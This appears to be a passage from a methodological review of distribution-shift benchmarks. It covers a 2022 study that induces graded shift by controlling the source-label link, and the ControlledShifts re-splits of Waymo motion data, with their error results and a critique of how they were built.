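Differences between hospitals or road scenes have no built-in severity scale, and ordering whole datasets by distance is difficult, as the uncertainty probes showed. Researchers can instead create a graded shift by choosing the training data. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) does this with tumour slides and satellite photos. At the strongest setting, all training examples from one source have one label and all examples from another source have the other label, so the source alone predicts the label. Weaker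 settings mix the labels. As the link between source and label grew stronger, ordinary supervised models became less accurate under shift, and at the most extreme setting self-supervised models did best.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-splits real driving data by measured properties. It uses about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which models must predict where road users will go next. The first benchmark scores each scene for safety relevance, trains models on the lower 85% and tests them on the top 15%. The second splits scenes the same way by the number of background road users, those who don't influence the car's behaviour, and also removes these road users from the test scenes. The third converts road layouts into graphs, groups similar ones and holds out the most distinctive groups.

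With a random split, the average error in the predicted final position rose by less than 1% from validation to test scenes. It rose by 11% in the safety benchmark, 21% in the background benchmark and 13% in the road-layout benchmark. The researchers scored five models on quality, measured against a simple baseline that ignores the map and other road users, and on stability, measured against the same model trained and tested on the random split. The two rankings were nearly opposite. The simple baseline was the most stable, but its error on the held-out scenes was 8 to 13 metres, compared with 2 to 3 metres for Wayformer, which had the highest quality score.

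The held-out scenes can be easier or harder regardless of the shift, so Navarro and colleagues go too far when they write that re-splitting leaves the induced shift as the only difference. For example, many held-out road layouts are straight corridors, and most models had fewer predicted collisions there. Testing the models from the random split on the same held-out scenes, excluding any they had trained on, would help separate the difficulty of the scenes from the effect of the shift.

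Each of the three benchmarks also has only one held-out set, so ControlledShifts is still a fixed-degree benchmark. The safety scores and the counts of background road users have a natural order, unlike the road layouts. The researchers could divide the top 15% into three bands of about 2,250 scenes each and report the error in each band, without collecting new data or retraining a model.
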